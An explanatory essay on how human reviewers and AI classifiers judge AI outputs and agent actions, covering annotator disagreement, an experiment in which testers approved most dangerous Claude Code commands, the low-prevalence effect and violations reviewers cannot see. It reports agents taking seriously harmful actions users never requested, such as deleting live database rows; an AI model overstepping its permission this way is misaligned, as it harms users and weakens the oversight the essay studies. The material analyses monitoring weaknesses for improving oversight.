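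Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analysed 4.3 million decisions by moderators of 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. In about one case in seven, at least two moderators made opposing decisions. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases but only 5% of the undisputed ones. Disputes were also relatively common over harassment and "brigading", in which users of one community disrupt another, but seldom arose over formatting or links. Moderators must work out what a writer meant to identify trolling, but not to check a formatting rule such as a limit on title length.

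The one-in-seven figure differs from the rate at which people disagree, because almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated decision, often by a crude keyword filter that a person overruled. In one case, a filter for racist terms removed a joke in which the writer called themselves a "europoor". The figure also misses some disagreement, because a case counts as undisputed even if only one moderator looked at it.

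### Why reviewers draw the line in different places

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) separate three sources of disagreement about whether an AI output is safe. Some annotators make mistakes, such as also judging the user's message when asked to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others read the same rule differently because its wording is ambiguous. People who understand both the task and the rule may still disagree about what counts as harm because they hold different values.

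Each source of disagreement needs its own remedy. If a reviewer is judging the wrong text, clearer instructions, training and quality checks can help, but a more precise definition of harm won't. If the rule is ambiguous, it needs to be revised, because training cannot teach reviewers an answer that the rule's writers never decided on. If reviewers' values differ, somebody has to decide whose view the rule should express. More training may then make reviewers comply, but it doesn't settle that question. A majority vote hides which of these problems occurred because it reduces them all to a single label.

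Ambiguity in a rule is often hard to separate from disagreement about values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle that AI outputs should encourage freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. Making this principle more precise means choosing between competing ideas of freedom and equality. The wording may be vague because its drafters could not agree on anything clearer.

Oesterling and colleagues build "annotator policy models" to find out how each annotator decides on labels. An AI system first marks which concepts appear in each text, such as a mention of a weapon or a chatbot changing the subject. The researchers then fit a simple model that predicts one annotator's labels from those concepts. In one version, the model is a list of combinations of concepts. It labels a text "unsafe" if the text contains any combination on the list, and "safe" otherwise. Comparing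 two annotators' lists shows where their standards differ.

The researchers first tested the method on AI annotators, whose labels it predicted with 71% to 83% accuracy. When they told one AI annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, the fitted models revealed the difference. For some annotators, however, the models identified only about half of the texts the annotator had called unsafe.

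Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations between users and a chatbot. They compared each person's model with one fitted to the labels of safety experts, and found three recurring differences:

- Some people called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the chatbot had answered safely. The researchers class this as a mistake about the task.
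- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The instructions didn't settle whether deflection was good enough.
- Some objected to friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which the instructions also left open.

In the examples the researchers present, the experts had called the reply safe. But someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't politely ignore a racist remark isn't obviously wrong. Counting such "unsafe" labels as false alarms would hide a gap in the rule.

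The method infers annotators' reasons from their labels alone, which limits what it can establish. A person who flags a safe reply to a hateful message may have misread the task, or may have understood it and decided that the chatbot should have objected. The labels would be similar in either case. Asking annotators for their reasons could help distinguish the two, but Oesterling and colleagues point out that this is costly and that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision.

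Groups of raters also differ on average. In one DICES conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and then brought up Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, raters with a college education objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, which looked like medical advice, while raters with less education did not. The researchers don't claim that age or education caused these differences.

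Röttger and colleagues cite similar results from other studies. Annotators who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, while young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic. Instructions that drew attention to the bias against African American English reduced it but did not remove it. A company that hires different annotators may therefore get different judgments under the same written rule, which raises the question of whose judgment should count.

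Culture affects how people apply rules as well as what they find harmful. Hannikainen and colleagues found that people's preference for following a rule's letter varied markedly across 15 field sites, because moral views of the act influenced verdicts more in some places than in others. Societies also weigh intentions differently. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes an experiment in which Indigenous iTaukei Fijians judged accidental harms more severely than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. If a rule depends on what a speaker meant, people in different countries may therefore reach different verdicts even with a perfect translation.

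In BabelSafe, agreement with the dataset's labels depended less on language than on the difficulty of the items. It ranged from 85.0% in Spanish to 91.5% in Chinese for seed queries, and from 69.5% in Italian to 75.0% in Chinese for responses. Both ranges are much narrower than the 15.5-point gap between the two types of item. However, each language group judged its own items, often under its own country's rules, so these figures don't show whether people from different cultures would agree about the same output.

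### Judging facts and judging violations

Even a reviewer who accepts a rule may answer differently depending on how the question is asked. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and guidelines for an online forum. An item broke a rule if it had any of three listed features, so a meal high in sugar broke the meal policy.

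For each rule, the researchers gathered 2,000 images or comments. Without seeing the rule, 20 people reported whether each item had each of the three features, and the researchers recorded a violation whenever a person reported at least one. In a separate condition, 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. Each condition produced 40,000 verdicts per rule.

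People judged a rule broken less often than they judged its factual conditions present. The two judgments should match, because the rule depends entirely on those conditions. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets.

The gap was usually wider for items whose facts were in dispute. Under the meal policy, verdicts from the two conditions differed significantly for 37.8% of all images and for 63.3% of contentious images, those on which at least a fifth of the fact-based verdicts disagreed with the rest. Under the forum guidelines, they differed significantly for only 3.5% of all comments.

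Balagopalan and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. It remained when people reporting facts also learned the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Asking people for their verdict before or after they identified the features made no significant difference, nor did asking about compliance instead of violation.

The researchers suggest that people give the item the benefit of the doubt when judging whether it breaks a rule. Wrongly saying that a dog breaks the building's rules may do its owner an injustice, while wrongly calling it large only misdescribes it. The experiments did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, asking reviewers for a verdict raises their threshold for finding a violation.

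Balagopalan and colleagues classify all the questions in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues as factual, because they ask whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech rather than whether it violates a content policy. The 93.7% agreement therefore may not hold for reviewers who know that their answer will block something.

Developers could avoid the shift in threshold by having reviewers report facts and having someone else, or a program, apply the rule. OpenAI partly did this when it replaced its question about potential harm with narrower ones about a reply's content. The reports also record why an output was blocked. If the rule changes, developers can apply the new version to the old reports, provided it depends on the same facts.

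Applying a rule mechanically still leads to mistakes, because terms like "large" and "high in sugar" require judgment and small errors add up. If people wrongly report each of three features in 5% of harmless items, and these errors are independent, about 14% of harmless items will have at least one reported feature and receive a veto. When Balagopalan and colleagues trained AI models on the fact-based labels, the models flagged more items that people had passed when asked directly, and lost as much accuracy as if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been corrupted.

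A list of facts also omits whatever its writers did not think of, so reviewers who fill in a checklist cannot take account of an unusual context, as they could if they gave a direct verdict. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which procedure is correct, and note that juries usually deliver a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact.

Whether to apply a rule strictly or allow for reviewers' leniency should depend on whether missed violations or mistaken vetoes are worse. If a violation must never happen, it makes sense to collect facts and apply the rule strictly, because reviewers tend to be lenient and would let some close calls through. For everyday rules, leniency is useful because when violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more mistaken vetoes than correct ones.

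### A borderline example: a slur quoted for teaching

Suppose a chatbot's written rule bans "offensive language", and a teacher asks it for a lesson on wartime propaganda. The reply reproduces the caption of a real poster, including an ethnic slur, and explains how such posters worked. Oesterling and colleagues use the phrase "offensive language" to illustrate ambiguity, because it doesn't settle whether quoting such language to teach is a violation.

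In a hypothetical case, four reviewers judge an AI reply that quotes a slur for a teacher's lesson. Ana vetoes the reply because it contains a slur. Ben passes it because it insults nobody. Carla vetoes it because the teacher's message also included a pupil's abusive remark, although she is supposed to judge only the reply. David knows that the rule was meant to allow quotation, but he vetoes the reply because he believes no lesson should print the word. The three vetoes therefore have different reasons. Carla needs clearer instructions, and Ana and Ben need a clearer rule, but neither change would remove David's objection.

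*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five things that a definition of hate speech should address: which groups it protects, whether these include socially dominant groups, who is speaking, how the text refers to the group, and what effects it may have. The speaker matters because members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur to weaken it. A chatbot belongs to no such group, so a rule written for human speakers would need to cover chatbots separately. For the propaganda lesson, how the text refers to the group matters most, because the reply mentions the slur without using it against anyone.

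A revised rule might forbid replies that use a slur to describe or address someone, but allow replies to quote one from a named source if the user asked about that source. Reviewers can now answer factual questions about whether the reply contains a slur, whether the slur is in a quotation, whether the reply names the source, and whether the user asked about that source. Ana and Ben should both pass the lesson.

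The teacher then asks for five invented captions in the same style, as an exercise in spotting propaganda techniques. The captions have no source, so the revised rule forbids any slurs in them, even though the exercise may be worthwhile. If the rule-writers add an exception for genuine teaching material, reviewers must again guess at the user's purpose, and some of the old disagreement will return. If they instead ban slurs in all circumstances, nearly everyone will apply the rule the same way, but the original lesson becomes a violation. Rule-writers can often get more agreement by making a rule cruder, but users then lose outputs that would have done no harm.

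### Reserving vetoes for egregious violations

A defender of vetoes can reply that cases like a quoted slur don't matter to the safety of a system, and that reviewers could save their vetoes for outputs that almost everyone would reject. There is good evidence that people agree more about extremes. Röttger and colleagues cite a study in which crowd workers agreed most at the two ends of a scale of hatefulness. They also cite an eight-country survey in which views of sexually explicit language varied widely, while people in every country regarded support for mass murder or human trafficking as very harmful.

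This reply is strongest for the kind of catastrophe Saunders and colleagues had in mind, but it depends on how the rule is written. Khurana and colleagues argue that a definition should make its borderline explicit, for example by saying whether it covers everything that might make a forum unpleasant or only extreme cases that may break the law. The words "egregious" and "severe" don't set a borderline, because each reviewer has to decide how bad is bad enough. A rule against "extremely dangerous chemistry" therefore invites the kind of disagreement that Röttger and colleagues found with their one-sentence definition. A ban on production instructions for any substance on a published list of chemical weapons leaves much less to personal judgment.

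Limiting a rule to egregious violations also creates new borderline cases. Suppose that 10,000 outputs include 200 clear violations and 60 disputed cases under an ordinary rule, but only 10 clear violations and 5 disputed cases under the narrower one. The number of disputed cases falls, but their share of the outputs that someone might veto rises from 23% to 33%. Whether this happens in practice depends on how many outputs fall just short of being egregious. The reply works best when the worst outputs are much worse than the rest.

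The owners of such a rule must also let everything below the line through or find another way to deal with it. Once the rule no longer covers milder harms, passing them stops counting as a miss, so the measured miss rate may improve even though reviewers are no more careful and the system's outputs are no safer. A fair comparison between the two rules would have to include the harm that the narrower one permits.

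Reviewers must be able to recognise an egregious violation. Support for mass murder is easy to condemn because the problem is visible in the words. A flaw in an engineering design could kill just as many people but look like an ordinary number in a table. Reviewers who agree that a design must not contain such a flaw might still approve a design that has one, so a rule based on the severity of the outcome also needs to list signs they can check.

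## Noticing rare violations among routine approvals

A list of signs to check helps only if the reviewer is checking for them. Studies of agreement mostly avoid this problem because they show people an item and ask whether it breaks a rule, so people know what to look for. A developer who approves an AI agent's commands gets no such reminder and is mostly trying to finish a piece of work.

Recognising a violation when asked about it is much easier than noticing one unprompted. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an extreme example, in which Wolfe and colleagues hid a picture of a gorilla in chest scans that 24 radiologists were searching for lung nodules. Only four radiologists reported the gorilla, though the other 20 would presumably have recognised it if someone had pointed to it.

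### The Claude Code experiment

The most direct evidence on approval prompts comes from Claude Code, which originally asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) details the test that Willison describes. A research vendor paid the 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The danger was visible in the prompt, so hidden effects don't explain the testers' misses.

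Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether to approve each action instead of the user. The following table is derived from Anthropic's published totals.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. If both had reviewed every command and either could veto, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

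The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. Testers who reach 50 prompts may tend to approve quickly, so part of the decline could reflect who they were rather than how long they had been working.

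The experiment may exaggerate how careless people are with their own projects. The testers' own files weren't at stake, and some may have assumed that a destructive command could do no harm in a test environment. But knowing they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful. Anthropic had a reason to want a large gap, because it published the results to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. It also built the classifier, and testing it on the kind of commands it was designed to catch would make it look better. These are good reasons to distrust the exact size of the gap, though only an enormous bias could make a reliable reviewer miss 86% of clear dangers.

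Anthropic's data from real use is consistent with this. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. But users choose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

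Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured what a typical tester did rather than what a careful one could do.

### Approval fatigue

In the earlier post, "approval fatigue" means that people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users now approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless.

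Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them for a whole piece of work, but only 3% of permission prompts. Evidently they read the plans. But users may reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous step in a plan.

Many users have also stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, often broad enough to cover practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so those sessions have no human veto to evaluate.

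### What a pass from such a reviewer is worth

Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for the testers or for the classifier in the same experiment, so nobody outside the company can tell how often the testers blocked harmless commands. The nearest substitute for the testers' rate is the 3% of prompts that ordinary users reject, which is rough because some of those rejections were surely correct and others had nothing to do with safety.

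With a miss rate of 86.4% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, the value of a pass is:

P(pass given violation) / P(pass given harmless) = 0.864 / 0.97 ≈ 0.89

If 0.5% of commands are dangerous before review, about 0.45% of those that pass are dangerous. When a reviewer has already answered 50 prompts and blocks only 5% of dangerous commands, the dangerous share after review is about 0.98 times the share before, so a pass is almost no evidence that a command is safe.

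A lower false-alarm rate wouldn't change this conclusion. Even if the testers had never blocked a harmless command, the ratio would still have been 0.864.

Testers' vetoes are more informative than their approvals. On these figures, a tester is about four and a half times as likely to veto a dangerous command as a harmless one. But if 50 of 10,000 commands were dangerous, testers would veto about 7 dangerous commands and almost 300 harmless ones.

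The earlier post reports that the classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff. Combined with the 11% of dangerous commands it missed in the experiment, this gives a ratio of about 0.11, though the two figures come from different sets of commands and probably different versions of the classifier. The earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted, which would make the ratio 0.17. With either ratio, a pass from the classifier is much better evidence of safety than a pass from a typical tester.

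### Why people miss rare targets

The testers probably missed dangerous commands partly because of fatigue and partly because such commands were rare. Each tester saw only one among many harmless commands, and people are worse at finding a target when it is rare, even if it looks exactly the same. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and two colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with volunteers who searched for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). In a similar experiment with guns and knives, described in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, volunteers missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags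 contained one, and about 40% when only one bag in 50 did.

Professionals also miss more targets when the targets are rare. The same article describes a study at a Boston hospital in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work, at one or two a week. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When a group of radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. The clinic and the research session differed in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But Wolfe reports similar effects in specialists who read cervical cancer tests and in newly trained airport screeners.

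Detection may depend on how rare each kind of target is, not just on how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A safety rule also usually forbids many things. Reviewers who often catch rude replies could still be poor at catching the one reply in several thousand that helps someone make a weapon.

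### Raised thresholds and weaker discrimination

When targets are rare, people can miss a larger share of them because they want more evidence before reporting one, or because they have become worse at telling targets from everything else. The miss rate alone can't separate these explanations.

Suppose a reviewer judges how dangerous each item seems, and these judgments follow one bell curve for harmless items and another for violations. At first, the average violation seems two standard deviations more dangerous than the average harmless item, and the reviewer vetoes anything above a threshold halfway between the two averages. The table shows what happens if the reviewer raises the threshold by one standard deviation, or keeps it the same while the gap between the averages shrinks to one standard deviation because violations come to seem less dangerous.

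| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 16% | 16% |
| Higher threshold | 50% | 2% |
| Weaker discrimination | 50% | 16% |

A reviewer who misses more violations because their threshold for flagging them has risen could reverse the change by becoming more suspicious. If the reviewer has instead become worse at telling violations from acceptable actions, the extra misses come with no drop in false alarms, and greater suspicion would reduce the misses only by raising the false alarm rate above its original level.

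Rarity mostly affects people's threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches for rare targets (present in 1% to 30% of trials) and searches for common ones (40% to 60%). Thresholds were on average 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare. The ability to tell targets from non-targets differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero. Professionals' thresholds shifted about as much as novices' did.

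The true shift may be somewhat smaller. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when unimpressive results go unpublished. The researchers also could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Few studies used targets rarer than 1%, but dangerous commands are probably rarer than that for most users.

Raising the threshold when violations are rare isn't irrational. In signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such decisions, a reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of errors should flag an item only if what they see is at least this many times as likely to come from a violation as from a harmless item:

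(harmless items / violations) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

A reviewer minimizes expected harm by vetoing an item when the evidence is at least a certain number of times as likely if the item is a violation as if it is acceptable. If half the items are violations and misses and false alarms are equally harmful, that threshold is 1. If 0.5% are violations, it is 199, and a miss would have to be 199 times as harmful as a false alarm to bring it back to 1. For some commands it surely is, but a false alarm interrupts the user's work immediately, while the harm from a miss may appear much later or fall on someone else.

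The testers' decline from 17% to 5% fits either explanation. If their false-alarm rate stayed at 3%, they became much worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. If it fell to about 0.5%, they could have been just as good at telling them apart but more reluctant to block. To settle this, Anthropic would need to publish how often the testers blocked harmless prompts at different points in a session.

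Wolfe thinks a higher threshold is only part of the explanation. People also give up the search sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews eye-tracking studies in which people searching for rare targets looked at fewer objects in each image and were less likely to identify a target even after looking straight at it. At an approval prompt, the equivalent of giving up early would be clicking "approve" before reading to the end of the command.

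### The effect of feedback

Caruso and colleagues found larger threshold shifts in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably strengthens people's expectation of finding nothing next time. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the shift in workplaces where reviewers seldom learn whether they were right.

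Reviewers of AI outputs usually work without such feedback. A user of a coding agent gets no message confirming that an approved command was safe. But the user sees that the agent carried on and nothing broke, and may take this as confirmation. If so, a long run of harmless approvals would affect the user much as feedback affects participants in a laboratory.

### When rarity widens the category

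When violations become rare, people can also start to flag cases they would earlier have approved. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 students judged whether each of a thousand dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% during the experiment, and they started to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The shift also occurred in later experiments, even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become less common, told them to be consistent, or offered $10 to the most consistent participants. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

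The same happened with more complicated judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people saw more of the neutral faces as threatening. In the experiment closest to a veto, participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

This shifts judgments in the opposite direction from the low-prevalence effect. If a developer trains a chatbot to break its rules less often, annotators may gradually start to flag replies they would once have passed. Vetoes would then fall more slowly than violations, and the developer would underestimate its progress. A written rule may slow this drift, but the experiments don't show by how much because they gave people no detailed rule to apply.

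Feedback seems to decide which effect is stronger. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that people who were told whether each answer was right became more reluctant to report a rare category, while people who weren't told widened it. The widening is less dependable outside simple sorting tasks. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which, without feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on thresholds. Expertise may matter too. In *Hip fracture or not*, novices flagged fractures more readily when fractures were rare, while experts did so when they were common. Neither group's ability to tell fractures from healthy bones changed.

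Claude Code's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, even though the lack of explicit feedback on approval prompts might be expected to make them stricter, or at least no more lenient. A plausible reason is that people can widen a category only if they look at the items. The students had to judge every dot, whereas a user can approve a prompt without judging it. The same person could therefore reject harmless borderline commands when reading carefully and approve clearly dangerous ones when not.

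### Remedies that change what reviewers see

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that increased the detection of rare targets was adding short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people received feedback.

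Chen and Howe describe a procedure in which volunteers searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. Along the way they saw ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and received feedback on those. Their miss rate on the rare targets became no higher than on the common ones. But their false-alarm rate rose, so the bursts had made them readier to report a target without making them better at telling targets from other items. In later studies with cervical cancer specialists and airport screeners, bursts also improved that ability. Other research suggests that the benefit wears off within a few dozen trials, so reviewers would need frequent bursts.

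Spreading the extra targets through the work seems to do just as well. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. In ordinary trials, a T was present 10% of the time and the students got no feedback. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback to 250 ordinary ones. Some students got the added trials in a single burst, where half the trials contained a T. Others got them as "probe trials", which were scattered at random among the ordinary ones and always contained a T. Both groups found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

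The benefit was narrow, however. When students had to look for both a T and an O, probes helped most with the letter that appeared in them more often. Eye tracking suggested that the probes drew people's eyes towards shapes like the probed letter rather than making them search more thoroughly. If this carries over to text, planting destructive deletions among a user's approval prompts would make the user better at noticing deletions, but might do little to help them notice violations that nobody thought to plant, such as a command that sends private files to a stranger.

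Chen and Howe also tested whether planted targets could replace a second reader in breast cancer screening. In their laboratory version, two people normally checked each image, and 4% of the images had a target. In the alternative, one person checked each image and used the time saved to check added images with known targets, which raised the share of images with targets to 44%. People found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe saw no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell images with targets from those without, and advised against trying the method in clinics. They tested only 14 first readers, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

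Planted items also take up reviewers' time. If 0.5% of real items are violations, raising the share reviewers see to 10% takes about 106 planted violations for every 1,000 real items, and raising it to 50% takes 990, which nearly doubles the work. Many countries already require airports to project fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, though mainly to train and monitor the screeners. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which the fakes appeared in 4% of images. Managers of paid content moderators could also plant violations, but people who use a coding agent for their own work may not put up with them.

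Higher stakes can help as well. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned larger rewards than others. How often a target appeared still affected detection more than the size of its reward.

### Asking a different question

Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and others in which a change of instructions eliminated the low-prevalence effect. Instead of saying whether a target was present, people picked the item that most resembled one. When there was a target, they often picked it, no matter how rare targets were.

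People did better here when they compared items, which counts against the claim that yes-or-no flags are more dependable than comparisons. But when comparing, they picked an item every time, even when there was no target. In a follow-up, Gillies and Kosovicheva asked people to pick the most suspicious item and then say whether it was a target. The low-prevalence effect returned in the second answer.

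Asking people to pick the most worrying action from a batch could still be useful when nobody has to act on every choice. A reviewer might pick one of 20 finished actions for an expert to examine. This requires one expert check per batch, and the reviewer can't satisfy the request by approving everything. It wouldn't work for an agent waiting for permission to continue, since the user would have to interrupt one action in every 20 even if all were harmless.

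### Fewer and weightier prompts

Removing harmless items from reviewers' queues will also make them see violations more often. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend that developers define in advance what an AI agent may do without permission, and save prompts for decisions that need human judgment. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the user can see how they relate. Before a consequential step, the system could require explicit verification or offer several options instead of a single "approve" button. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest compulsory breaks and rotating people between tasks. They base these proposals on earlier research into automation and attention, and haven't tested them as a package.

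The error rates that Anthropic published for its earlier classifier suggest how much filtering could achieve. The classifier has two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then clears most of the false alarms. The fast filter alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. With both stages, the classifier flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of overreaching ones. For 10,000 actions that include 50 violations, these rates give roughly the following results.

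| What the reviewer is asked about | Prompts | Violations among them | Share of prompts | Violations no reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 0 |
| Actions the fast filter flags | 892 | 47 | 5% | 3 |
| Actions both stages flag | 81 | 42 | 51% | 8 |

In the last row, violations are about as common as the targets in the experiments where people did well, and the reviewer has less than 1% as many prompts to read. But the reviewer only helps if they catch violations at a much higher rate than Claude Code's testers did, and nobody has yet measured whether they would. They might trust the filter too much, or assume after a few false alarms that the next warning is false too.

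With filtering, the eight remaining violations also go ahead without anyone being asked, though that is still far fewer than the 43 that would get through if a reviewer like the average tester answered all 10,000 prompts. Auto mode often leaves the person out even when the classifier blocks an action. Claude usually looks for a safer route by itself or asks the user for permission, and Claude Code returns to manual approvals only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

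## Violations that do not show in what the reviewer sees

The testers of Claude Code could have refused the dangerous command by reading the prompt, because the danger was written there. A hidden violation, by contrast, is one that an attentive reviewer who knows the rule would still approve after studying everything on the screen. Such violations occur even when training has not taught a system to get past its reviewers.

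A violation can escape a reviewer in four main ways. A statement may have an implied or coded meaning that the reviewer doesn't know. A flaw may be recognisable only to an expert. The harm may depend on facts outside the item, or it may build up over several steps that are each permitted. A different reviewer with the right knowledge might catch coded language and technical flaws. When the decisive fact is missing from the item, even the best reviewer would need information from outside it.

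### Implied and coded meaning

A statement can break a rule against hate speech without containing a hateful word. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) examines "dogwhistles", expressions that mean one thing to the general public and another to an in-group. When a politician criticises "cosmopolitan" people, many listeners think of the well-travelled, while others recognise an attack on Jews. Nobody can tell from the words alone which meaning the speaker intended, and the speaker can always claim the innocent one. Language models may also learn from text that contains dogwhistles, so a chatbot could conceivably repeat one without anybody intending it.

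Reviewers who don't know a coded term will pass a statement that relies on it. UC Irvine's *Kopstein study maps link between explicit and implicit antisemitic content* (2025) describes two Reddit communities whose members shared antisemitic terms that the platform's moderators didn't understand. A reviewer who knows that "cosmopolitan" can be antisemitic code would still raise mostly false alarms by vetoing every use, because most people who use the word mean no harm by it.

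Implied hate can also be more common than open hate. For *Latent Hatred* (2021), three crowd workers sorted each of about 19,000 tweets into explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. At least two workers labelled 4,909 tweets as implicit hate and 933 as explicit hate, though such proportions depend on which tweets the researchers collect. All three workers agreed on 45.6% of tweets, even though they had a definition and examples and had passed a short test. Some disagreements were only about whether the hate was explicit or implicit.

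*Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021) found that annotators agreed more often on implicit hate than on explicit hate, though agreement was modest overall, with a kappa of 0.40. The annotators had experience with online hate and at least four weeks of training. One suggested explanation is that the instructions covered implicit hate in more detail, which would fit the large effect of detailed guidelines that Röttger and colleagues found. Another is that open slurs are hard to judge when nothing shows whether the writer belongs to the group and is reclaiming the word.

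Reviewers who know to look for implied meaning can therefore recognize it. Neither dataset can show how much of it ordinary reviewers miss, because annotators also supplied the correct answers.

### Harm that only an expert would recognise

Code offers better evidence, because researchers can plant a flaw and then count how many reviewers find it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, most of them experienced developers, review 160 lines of code with two security flaws. One flaw wrote users' unencrypted passwords to a log file whenever a certain database error occurred. The other protected passwords with an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. Two security engineers found both flaws while helping to prepare the experiment.

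Of the 33 reviewers who received no special instructions, one noticed the logged passwords (3%) and seven noticed the outdated method (21%). Of another 41 who were told that the researchers were interested in security problems, 46% noticed the passwords and 61% noticed the outdated method. Many of the reviewers who missed the flaws could therefore have found them if they had been thinking about security.

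Reviewers still missed about half of the logged-password flaws and two fifths of the outdated methods. Those who missed the outdated method despite the instruction mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. Adding a security checklist made no significant difference, even when the researchers cut it to seven questions relevant to this code. A checklist can remind a reviewer to ask whether passwords are properly protected, but the reviewer has to know which methods are secure.

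Reviewers of an AI agent's code have the same difficulty. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a "silent defect", which broke a written requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions. They could read the requirements, inspect the code and run it on their own examples, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects.

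Success rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate and 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants fixed 75% of one kind of defect and 8% of another, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how people would do with other defects.

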